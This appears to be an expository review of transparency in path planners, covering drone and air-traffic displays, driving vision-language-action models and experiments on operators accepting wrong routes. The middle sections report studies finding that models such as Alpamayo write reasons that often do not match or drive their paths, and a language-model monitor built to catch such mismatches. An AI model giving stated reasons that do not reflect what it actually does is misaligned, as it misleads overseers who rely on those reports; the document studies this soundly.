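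They had expected Informed RRT* to be harder to understand, because its random choices make it hard to predict. But people could see the randomness by running the planner twice and noticing that the points landed in different places. Theta* gives the same result each time, which reveals less about how it works.

The questions may also have favoured Informed RRT*. One asked whether the planner always finds the same route in the same situation. Seeing two different routes is enough to answer "no" for Informed RRT*, but no number of identical routes can prove that the answer for Theta* is "yes". Another asked whether the planner always finds the shortest route. With the settings used in the study, Informed RRT*'s routes could look obviously too long, while Theta*'s were close to the shortest. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't show that random planners are easier to understand in general.

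### Practice, and what the test measured

Because everyone saw the levels in the same order, practice could also explain the rising scores. By level 5, people had spent an average of about 40 minutes on one planner and had already answered the same questions four times. In both groups the biggest gain came at level 2, when people saw the questions for the second time.

Zou and Borst kept the order fixed because each level contains everything in the levels below it, so anyone who started at level 5 would have remembered the details when they moved down. A comparison group that stayed at level 1 for all five rounds would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

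At least some of the improvement seems to come from the pictures. People answered the question about search trees better once the tree appeared. Several people in the Informed RRT* group had said the planner always finds the same route, but corrected themselves after seeing its random points.

A bigger limitation for people who check routes is that the study tested whether participants understood an algorithm, not whether they could spot a bad route. None of the eight questions asked them to approve or reject a route. Knowing how Theta* joins cells doesn't help anyone notice that a crane is missing from the map. Participants also had up to an hour to study one planner, while the delivery operator has thirty seconds to check a route.

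### What supervisors of drone traffic want to see

In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (2026), Zou and Borst sort the information that a supervisor of drone traffic near an airport might need into three types. Operational transparency covers the proposed route, its purpose and its expected results, such as how close the drone will come to a plane. Engineering transparency covers the search, including which places the planner examined, in what order, and how it scored them. Domain transparency covers the limits that apply to any route, whether a person or a machine plans it, such as the drone's battery range and the required distance from other aircraft. These limits help explain both the route and the search. For example, if the display draws the battery range as an area on the map, the supervisor can see whether the route is possible and why the planner didn't search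 farther away.

Twelve air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts rated 20 pieces of information for three imagined situations: a single drone, many drones at once, and a planner that fails to find a route. Both groups rated operational information as clearly more useful than engineering information. One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." Participants were most interested in the search when the planner had failed. They worried about having too much information when supervising many drones. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings.

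These were opinions about displays that the participants had never used at work. In the dissertation *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou (2025) tested what people would actually look at. Sixteen drone experts and drone-traffic researchers each supervised simulated traffic for eight five-minute runs. They had to keep drones at least a kilometre from crewed aircraft and could use buttons to show or hide eight types of information.

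They relied most on markers showing where a drone would come closest to another aircraft. They used the slider for replaying the search in only 8 of the 128 runs. They hardly looked at the picture of what the planner had explored in normal runs, but used it more when the planner failed to find a route.

Ten of the 16 participants in the experiment preferred Informed RRT* to the grid-based planner, partly because its tree gave them ideas about where to look for a route. In one example, all the branches to the left had failed to cross an aircraft's path because of a headwind, which suggested trying the right. Participants' results were similar with both planners, however. In the harder of the two failure scenarios, 12 people solved the problem with Informed RRT* and 11 with the grid-based planner.

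The tree was useful here because people already knew that the planner had failed. The interface displayed a message, and the supervisor then had to find a route by hand. If a planner returns a bad route without warning, the supervisor has no such reason to open the tree. The experiment did not test that case.

### Why air traffic controllers want explanations

Most air traffic controllers are not experts in route planning, but they must make quick decisions about other people's safety. An earlier European project, ARTIMATION, offered controllers three displays of a proposed solution to a conflict between aircraft. One showed only the solution, one added a heat map of the good and bad paths the software had explored, and one added a step-by-step preview with an alternative. The controllers preferred the display with only the solution because they were short of time.

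Fennedy and colleagues therefore first asked why controllers would want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, asking them to imagine that an AI system had found a conflict in busy traffic and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 possible goals, the controllers considered whether they would need an explanation.

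All eight controllers wanted one for writing reports, and seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one for learning from the software, or for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. But when the controllers ranked the goals by importance, safety came first, and writing reports and justifying decisions to supervisors came last. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people.

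Only half of the controllers definitely wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the software. Some saw no point in analysing advice they had already decided to reject. Five saw no need for an explanation when they doubted whether they could trust a new system, and one of them said that someone who distrusts the software will be sceptical of its explanations too.

When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight controllers said they would accept it, and seven saw no need for an explanation. Skipping the explanation saves time when the controller and the software are both right. But if they have made the same mistake, the controller has no reason to look further.

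One controller suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. This would keep the screen clear during busy periods, but people are unlikely to press the button unless they already doubt the route. If the delivery operator shares the planner's assumption that the rail yard is clear, the route will look right and the operator probably won't press the button.

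## Errors that the display repeats or hides

An operator who presses a "Why?" button may get an answer that repeats the planner's mistake. If the planner's map omits a crane in the rail yard, the answer "the route is clear" matches the map, but the drone can still hit the crane.

A faithful explanation shows what determined the plan. It can still be wrong about the world, because the planner may have used bad data. An explanation that names a real hazard is unfaithful if that hazard played no part in the choice of route. An explanation that sounds sensible may also be unfaithful, since it is easy to write a sensible reason for almost any route.

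### One power line, four faults

Suppose the delivery drone can fly straight across a power line or take a detour around the end of it. Counting distance alone, the straight route costs 10 and the detour 14. Crossing the line should add 8, so a planner that works properly takes the detour. With these invented costs, four different faults would each send the drone over the line:

| | Straight route | Detour |
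|---|---|---|
| **No fault** | 10 + 8 = 18 | 14 |
| **Line missing from the map** | 10 | 14 |
| **Line priced too low** | 10 + 2 = 12 | 14 |
| **Search stops early** | 10 + 8 = 18 | Never found |
| **False reason given** | 10 + 8 = 18 | 14 + 1 + 5 = 20 |

In the last row, a crowd near the detour adds 1 and a penalty for sharp turns adds 5.

When the line is missing from the map, every display makes the straight route look safe, because each accurately reflects the planner's incomplete data. The risk map is all green, with no hatching for missing data. The list of alternatives shows the detour as a longer route with no advantage, and the written reason for choosing the straight route is that it is the shortest clear path.

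If the power line is on the map but costs only 2 to cross, a map coloured by cost has a pale patch where it should have a red one. If the map also shows the line itself, an operator who knows drones can see the route crossing it and question the colour. A list of alternatives helps if it includes the fact that the detour avoids a power line. The smallest-change method of Brandão and colleagues would also show that the planner would choose the detour once crossing the line costs more than 4. A written reason gives the operator something to check if it includes the crossing, as in "crosses a power line to save distance", but not if it is only "shortest route".

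Some planners, such as Informed RRT*, keep improving their route until they run out of time. If the search stops before it finds a better detour, the risk map correctly shows red along the chosen route, but the operator may assume that no better route exists. A list of the routes the planner completed would support that assumption because it would omit the detour. The stated reason "lowest-cost route" would also support it, and would be false. "Lowest-cost route found in two seconds" would be accurate, and the operator could ask for a longer search.

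In the last case, the written reason is that the drone crosses the line to avoid the crowd. If the software deletes the crowd and plans again, as in the removal test, the detour's total is 19 and the drone still crosses the line. Without the turning penalty, the detour's total is 15 and the software chooses it, so the penalty decided the route. Somebody may have set the penalty for a heavier drone, in which case the route is wrong. But an operator who believes the written reason will check the crowd and not the settings. The risk map can't show a turning penalty, and a list of alternatives shows it only if it breaks down each total.

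### Which faults need an outside source

The software can expose the early stop and the false reason from the planner's data, but besides drawing the data it has to search for longer, score a route that the operator suggests, or plan again without the supposed cause. For the line that was given too low a penalty, the software can show the penalty, but the operator has to know that it is too low.

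If a power line is missing from the planner's map, nothing calculated from that map can reveal it. The people checking the route need an independent source, such as the electricity company's map, live video or somebody who knows the area.

A second source is independent only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Two maps from the same aerial survey may both lack the same power line. Coloured marks on a camera picture may come from the same detection software the planner uses. The unmarked picture is a better check, although power lines are thin and easy to overlook. Before take-off there may be no video of the route, so checkers have only other maps and local knowledge.

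The outside source can also be wrong. The electricity company's map might include a line that workers took down last year. The operator can't tell which map is right, but knows which stretch to ask about.

### Planners that write their own reasons

A learned planner may have no costs for an engineer to look up. If its path crosses a power line, the engineer can't tell from the path whether the network missed the line or detected it and gave it too little weight.

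Some learned planners, called vision-language-action models, now take in camera pictures and produce both a movement and a written reason. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's model for cars. The model writes a short statement of a driving decision and its cause, such as nudging left because a bin is sticking out into the lane. A second network then produces a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

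The path doesn't necessarily follow from the reason, even though the reason comes first. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the second network also has access to the model's processed camera pictures. It can therefore base the path on the pictures without using the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other models that produce the text and the path from the same visual data without making the path depend on the text.

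NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that a model trained to imitate examples may give reasons that don't match its paths. They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards good reasons, good paths and agreement between the two, and they report that it improved agreement by 37%. Outside researchers tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 without this stage, but its 2026 successor, Alpamayo 1.5, included it.

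### Do the reason and the path agree?

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 reasons that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of those, the scene didn't support what the model had written. In one case, the model described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. Most reasons for following another car or staying in lane were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes were.

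Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so this rate may not hold for everyday driving.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler check with a worse result. When a model had written that it would go left or right, the check compared that direction with the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases (46%), no better than chance. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 (93%).

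That comparison is probably too harsh on Alpamayo. Where a road bends to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of its original heading. This happened in Yu and colleagues' example with the bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, but relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated reason. If many of Alpamayo's stated moves are small nudges like this one, bends in the road could hide them.

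Yu and colleagues also built a monitor that uses a general-purpose AI model to compare the reason with the path. The best version received the car's position relative to its lane and caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, with 4 false alarms. With only the raw coordinates of the path, the same model caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms.

A mismatch between a path and its reasons was a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. But in a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their reasons, so even a perfect mismatch monitor would miss those 5.

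### Does the reason affect the path?

A written reason and a planned path can agree without one causing the other. For example, a network that detects a red light may write that it is stopping for the light and also brake, but it might have braked even if it had written something else. Researchers test for this by changing the written reason, keeping the camera images the same, and checking whether the path changes.

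Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They replaced the stated decision with a different one, such as nudging right around a truck instead of left, and subtracted the effect of merely rewording the reason. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras. Three of the models drove the same set of real scenes:

| | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of changing the decision | Effect of deleting the reason |
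|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpamayo 1.5** | 46% | 19% | 0.2% |
| **Alpamayo-R1** | 49% | 15% | 7% |
| **AutoVLA** | 89% | 10% | 26% |

The last two columns give the average movement of the path as a share of its movement when the cameras went blank.

AutoVLA's reasons agreed with its paths most often, but changing the decision affected AutoVLA the least. Deleting the text affected it more, so AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some text there than on its content. With Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the reason moved the path barely further than rewording it. This suggests that the pictures usually lead to the same path anyway, although changing the reason can still change the path.

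Manalu and colleagues also edited the pictures to erase the object that the model had named in its reason. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object, which is encouraging, but the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right before the erasure and left after it, but its path stayed about the same.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case of text that matches a car's driving without influencing it. A model called ORION outputs text saying whether it will speed up, slow down or hold its speed. This matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Yet scrambling the words of a reason had almost the same effect on the path as leaving them in order, so their meaning can't have mattered much. Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its driving less often, partly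 because it still called for braking after the car had almost stopped. But when the researchers replaced its reasons, the path changed in the direction that the new text described.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for Alpamayo 1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. Its path did not change when they gave it contradictory reasons, but they tested this on only one scene. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator unlike the real roads Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model depend on the text more than usual. The results from Manalu and colleagues, on real scenes, fall in between and are the best guide. They show that the words have some influence on the path but the pictures have much more.

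Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models about cause and effect in traffic, for example whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Scores on these questions were almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the models' paths (−0.1). The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. An operator therefore shouldn't take a model's good explanation of a traffic scene as evidence that it drives well.

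Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a model's text steers the car, text describing an obstacle that isn't there can make it brake, and a false statement that the road is clear can be dangerous. In their tests, false text could override the camera input when an obstacle was inconspicuous, but not when it was a car blocking the lane. If the text is only loosely linked to the path, such errors do less harm, but the text doesn't explain the driving. A wrong reason is therefore a serious warning about the path when the link is close, but may mean very little when it is loose.

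A driving model can choose better paths without giving better reasons for them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 driving samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version's paths were often better even where its reasons were no better or had got worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with a critic that checks every step: the scene description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. The model's faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing method of aligning reasons and paths. But the score measures whether the steps are consistent, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce a fully consistent account while calculating the path in some other way.

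### A hazard warning from a separate component

Hazard descriptions can also come from a component that doesn't plan the path. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took pictures from real drives and edited in hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot. It tested seven planners on 3,181 edited scenes. Each planner's path entered the danger zone in more than 78% of the scenes, and some paths hardly changed when the hazard appeared. The test checked only one predicted path per scene, so a real car might have braked later.

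Luo and colleagues also built a Reminder Agent, a separate AI model that processes the same pictures using a list of hazard definitions. It reports whether there is a hazard, what type it is and which general strategy would suit it, such as stopping or giving way. It doesn't draw a path or control the car, so its report doesn't explain the planner's path.

The reports went to another AI model, which had to pick one of five strategies. It picked an acceptable one 70.71% of the time with the reports and 51.86% without them. Even with the reports, it still chose too careless a strategy for 29.18% of the hazards, down from 45.53%.

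No people took part, and the model chose its own strategy rather than judging a planner's proposed route. Luo and colleagues also give no separate figure for false alarms. An operator who sees warnings all day might start to ignore them if many were false.

A component on the drone similar to the Reminder Agent in *ExceptionDrive* could report a power line missing from the planner's map. But the Reminder Agent uses the same kind of camera pictures as the planners in *ExceptionDrive*, so if glare hides a hazard from the camera, the agent and the planners could both miss it. The agent may also miss hazards that its list doesn't cover.

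### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is fine

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how people react to wrong explanations. They showed 232 people videos of simulated drives in an automated car. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason (a cyclist), and a third gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason (merging right because of a cyclist).

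| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10)** | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| **Comfort relying on the car (0–10)** | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| **Confidence in its driving (0–10)** | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| **Would rely on the car, not take control** | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Among the explanations that got the action wrong, confidence was even lower for those describing an action that would have caused a crash.

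Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people thought less of the driving, even though it never changed. This reaction is reasonable if the text reflects what the car has detected, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. It is less reasonable if the text has little to do with the path, as with ORION, but a passenger can't tell which is the case.

The errors in this study were easy to notice because participants could see the pedestrian for themselves and watched every scene with all three explanations. An operator who reads that a drone is avoiding a crowd two kilometres away can't check this by looking. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong.

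The car always drove well, so the study shows only that a wrong explanation can turn people against good driving. It did not test bad driving with a convincing explanation, which is more likely to lead people to accept a plan they should reject. Participants also gave ratings and stated preferences rather than approving or rejecting a plan.

### Accurate warnings that are not faithful

For an operator who has to approve or reject a route, an accurate warning may be more useful than a faithful explanation of how the planner chose it. If a power line is missing from the planner's map, the faithful explanation is that the planner found no hazards. A warning based on the electricity company's map would not explain the planner's choice, but the operator needs it to judge the route.

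The results from Yu and colleagues give this argument some support. A reliable reason that didn't match its path explained the path poorly, but it still described the scene correctly and proposed a safe manoeuvre. Seven of the nine unsafe paths in that set contradicted their reasons, so someone who compared each path with its reason would have had grounds to question those seven.

Faithfulness matters more to an engineer fixing the planner, or to an operator trying to predict what the drone will do once the crowd has gone. An accurate warning can also do harm if the operator mistakes it for an explanation. Someone who sees "power line" beside the route may assume the planner has allowed for it. A label such as "On the electricity company's map, not on the planner's map" would prevent that mistake.

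## Experiments on rejecting a wrong route

A label or warning beside a route is useful only if the operator acts on it. Researchers can test this by mixing bad routes in with good ones and counting how many of each the participants accept. Most of the studies described so far did not do this, but two older sets of experiments did, one with airline pilots and the other with people supervising a military convoy.

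### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route shortly after take-off because of storms ahead. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They used a computer map that could show either the current weather or a forecast for one hour later. A second screen listed the fuel, time and turbulence for each route.

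Ten pilots, the sketching group, drew their own routes by clicking on points along the airways, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time. Ten others, the request group, could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten, the automatic group, had the same tools, and the computer also proposed a route at the start of each flight. By default, it looked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the proposal, keep the original route or make their own.

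Everyone planned the same four flights in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, who chose the computer's route. For the Joliet and New Orleans flights, the number includes pilots who chose any route that passed the storm on the same side as the computer's.

| Flight | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
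|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Portland to Northbrook** | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Oakland to Joliet** | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| **Cheyenne to San Antonio** | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Albuquerque to New Orleans** | A matter of judgement | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The sketching group never saw the computer's routes, so their numbers show how often pilots chose such a route unaided. On every flight, more pilots chose the route when the computer proposed it at the start, whether it was good or bad.

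On the Joliet flight, the proposal helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north.

The New Orleans flight had no clearly right route. The northern route was three minutes shorter, but the storm was moving that way. A third of the pilots went south to be safe, and the differences between the groups were small.

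### What the pilots examined

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group worked out a route on each side of it before choosing, but none of the other 20 pilots did.

Six pilots in the sketching group also stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to drawing the route point by point, which made pilots choose at one stage between turning towards the destination and continuing past the storm. Pilots who zoomed in to make this choice could see how close the direct leg came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast.

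Most of the pilots who got their route from the computer viewed the whole route on a national map. At that scale it looked clear of the storm, and they did not raise the possibility that the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation, because the pilots did check the route, but in a way that did not lead them to question the forecast.

### The poor route to San Antonio

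The researchers designed the San Antonio flight so that the computer would recommend a bad route. Thunderstorms covered much of the area, and some reached 43,000 feet, well above the plane's limit of 33,000. The computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, which can grow quickly in the Texas summer and close the gap. A western route was safer, although it had some turbulence.

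The computer chose the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain. The gap on the forecast map met the limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation, the computer proposed the western route. A pilot in the request group who chose the strictest limits to be careful would therefore have received the more dangerous route.

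One pilot in the sketching group took the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which means four pilots instead of one. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have taken the eastern route with either tool, dividing them at random would give a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The result is a warning, but the study was too small to establish the size of the effect.

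On this flight, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group, who saw the proposal first, worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Even so, four pilots in the automatic group took the poor route.

Several pilots looked at the computer's eastern route, then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route only because they found moderate turbulence on its last third. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the eastern route as the default, apparently without considering that the storms beside it might grow. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was better.

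Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. The sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose one leg at a time and turned east early to avoid storms south of Pueblo, Colorado. Those storms appeared on the forecast map but not on the current map, which was the right one for that early part of the flight. Another pilot in the sketching group flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

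The automatic group saw two sensible proposals before the poor one on the San Antonio flight, which may have made the poor one more convincing. The computer was clearly wrong on only one flight, so the study can't show how often pilots would catch other kinds of error.

### Dispatchers, and seeing the computer's route first

Airline dispatchers plan and monitor flights from the ground. Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that some now use AI software that can search weather, congestion and other data faster than a person. How a computer's proposal affects dispatchers therefore now matters in practice as well as in experiments.

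*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report to the pilot study, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith et al. (1997) used data from both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. "Brittleness" is the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. Smith et al. concluded that seeing a proposal early in their own evaluation can change how people see the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor proposal can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

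Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel*, a paper about a military planning tool, that the effect in the flight-planning research seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. This is plausible, because someone who has already studied the storms can compare the proposal with their own view.

The pilots' results give this idea little support by themselves. The request group could study the weather for as long as they liked before asking for a route, yet three of them took the eastern route, only one fewer than in the automatic group. However, not all of them used that time, as one pilot looked at the weather only briefly before asking. A direct test would give everyone the same proposal but require half of them to work on the problem before seeing it.

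### Supervising a convoy

An operator who approves a drone flight has a narrower choice than the pilots, who could draw any route they liked. Two US Army experiments come closer to the operator's job. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, the one they rode in and two unmanned ones. A program called RoboLeader suggested changes to the convoy's route, and the participants had to accept or reject them. Chen also led the work on the SAT model, and the experiments tested its level 2, the reasons behind a plan.

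Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed the first experiment. On the map, a solid line marked the planned route and icons marked possible dangers on it, such as a bomb, fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy came near one, RoboLeader suggested a detour, drawn as a dashed line. A commander reported by message whether the danger was real or had passed. If it had passed, the correct choice was to keep the convoy on its route.

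RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each operator over three half-hour missions, and six of them were wrong. The operators also had to watch camera pictures for armed people and answer questions from command. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided whether to accept it.

The three groups of 20 differed only in the text of RoboLeader's messages. The first group's messages recommended a change without giving a reason. The second group's gave a short reason, such as "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device, or homemade bomb). The third group's gave the same reason followed by the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours.

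| First experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6** | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| **Good suggestions rejected, out of 12** | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| **Trust rating (12–84)** | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| **Usability rating (8–56)** | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

People given no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. People given reasons accepted about a fifth, and did not reject significantly more of the good ones. Most of this benefit disappeared in a third group, which was given the age of the report as well as the reasons. The group given only reasons accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups.

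The averages hide large differences in how carefully individual operators checked. Of the 17 people who accepted no wrong suggestions, 15 had been given reasons. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those people were in the group without reasons.

Everyone had enough information to make the right decision without RoboLeader, because the commander had told them by message which dangers had passed. The reasons may still have helped by naming the danger, so that an operator who read "Potential IED" knew which of the commander's messages to look for. Reasons could help in this way only because operators had a source of information besides the planner.

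The consequences of a mistake were also unusual, because Wright and colleagues had told everyone that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original. Wrongly accepting it sent the convoy on a needless detour but not into danger, so an operator who wasn't sure had a good reason to accept. People might check more carefully if a wrong route could kill someone, as it could on the San Antonio flight.

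### Did ambiguous detail make people complacent?

Wright and colleagues argue that the age of the report created ambiguity. Operators couldn't tell from a number such as "1 hour" how confident RoboLeader was or what they should do about it. In their view, people responded by deferring to RoboLeader, a form of complacency. They also cite earlier research in which irrelevant or ambiguous information led people to defer in the same way.

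The design supports part of this argument. The two groups given reasons read the same messages except for the report's age, so that detail probably caused the difference in their results, unless it was chance. But no group read an extra detail that was clear, so the experiment can't show that ambiguity was the problem.

The survey asked whether the display was confusing, and its results show no sign of confusion. People who saw the report's age rated RoboLeader's usability about as highly as people who saw no reasons, and significantly higher than people who saw reasons alone. A designer who relied on the survey would not have found a problem, but people may not notice that a detail has confused them.

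The report's stated age may instead have reassured participants. An hour-old report sounds recent, and a precise number can make a message look well founded. The commander's messages arrived during the drive, so even an hour-old report was probably out of date by comparison. Participants who understood this could have used the age to reject more bad suggestions, but those who considered the age by itself could easily have taken it as a reason to agree. The high trust ratings in this group fit this explanation.

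Overload is another possible cause. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to compare where people looked on the screen with the decisions they made, looking for different causes of the same mistake. People given no reasons were probably complacent, but those given the most detailed messages were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and had difficulty putting it together.

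Under this explanation, the operator is trying to check but is too overwhelmed to succeed, whereas a complacent operator isn't checking. The difference matters to designers because an extra prompt to check might help a complacent operator but make things worse for an overwhelmed one.

Other measurements from the experiment don't fit the overload explanation well. The people who saw the report's age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw reasons alone, although these differences would not pass a strict correction for the number of scales tested. Pupil size and the number and length of glances did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 12 people in each group had complete eye data. One extra number also adds little to read, especially with the simulation paused. If people were overwhelmed, it was more likely because they couldn't tell what the number meant,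 in which case the overload and ambiguity explanations would be nearly the same.

The group that saw the report's age also did better on questions about the convoy's surroundings, averaging 3.85 points against 0.10 for the group given only reasons. Wright and colleagues suspect that the people who saw the age paid more attention to the surroundings and less to the route. But they didn't spot more armed people in the camera pictures, so the evidence for this is mixed.

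The evidence that the extra detail did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did. Even the evidence of harm should be treated with some caution, because the two groups given reasons did not differ significantly in total correct decisions (15.70 and 14.70 out of 18). A repeat of the experiment could still give the number but explain it, for example by adding that the commander's message was more recent. If the errors disappeared, that would support the idea that ambiguity caused them.

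### Lower trust in the group with the fewest errors

The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also gave the lowest trust ratings. Its ratings were statistically significantly lower than those of the group that saw the report's age, but not those of the group given no reasons. A more critical view was justified, since a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong.

People filled in the survey after all three missions, so the order of cause and effect is unclear. The reasons may have made them more sceptical, which led them to catch more errors, or may have helped them catch errors, which then lowered their trust. Either way, a company that chose among these three displays by asking users which one they trusted most or found easiest to use would not have chosen the one that worked best.

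### When people could see both routes

In the first experiment, people knew about dangers on the original route but nothing specific about the detour. In the second, Wright and colleagues put icons on both routes. They also made the reasons much longer, listing every event on either route and how much weight RoboLeader had given it. The third group again saw how old the reports were. Sixty new people took part, with the same number of good and bad suggestions.

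| Second experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| **Good suggestions rejected, out of 12** | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| **Trust rating (12–84)** | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |

This time, the reasons made no significant difference to either kind of error. Trust ratings were almost the same in all three groups. Twenty-five people accepted no wrong suggestions, and they were spread roughly evenly across the groups.

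With icons on both routes, people who were given no reasons seem to have become less willing to agree with RoboLeader, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment (1.00 compared with 3.25), but they also rejected far more good ones (3.75 compared with 0.85) and made slightly more mistakes overall. The drop in wrong suggestions accepted therefore doesn't show that people who know about both routes can do without reasons.

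The comparison between the experiments is imperfect. Different people took part in each, and the second task was harder because participants had to weigh the dangers on two routes. But the comparison does show why counting only incorrect acceptances can mislead, since the extra icons would look like a great success by that measure alone.

The second experiment could also have missed a benefit. People who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, which left little room for improvement. The groups also differed on a questionnaire, taken before the experiment, that measures how prone a person is to complacency with automation. In the group that saw only reasons, 15 of the 20 people scored in the higher half, compared with eight of those who saw no reasons and nine of those who also saw the report's age.

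That imbalance matters because people with high scores rejected fewer wrong suggestions. This difference was clear in the two groups that were shown reasons and absent in the group that wasn't. Reasons may therefore have helped people who were already inclined to check, and the uneven groups may have hidden some of the benefit. This possibility needs testing, because the group shown reasons alone had only five low scorers.

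The reasons may have saved some effort even if they did not reduce errors. People who received them had smaller pupils on average, which can be a sign of less mental work. They also took longer to accept good suggestions, probably because they had much more to read.

Wright and colleagues again suggest that seeing the age of the reports encouraged complacency, citing worse performance and shorter decision times. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The rise from 0.90 to 1.50 incorrect acceptances was not statistically significant, and the total number of correct decisions was almost identical, at 13.30 and 13.40 out of 18. People who saw the report's age were faster when they made a mistake (12.7 seconds compared with 15.2), but that difference also narrowly missed significance. Quick wrong answers may come from either carelessness or misplaced confidence.

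### Short text beside a map

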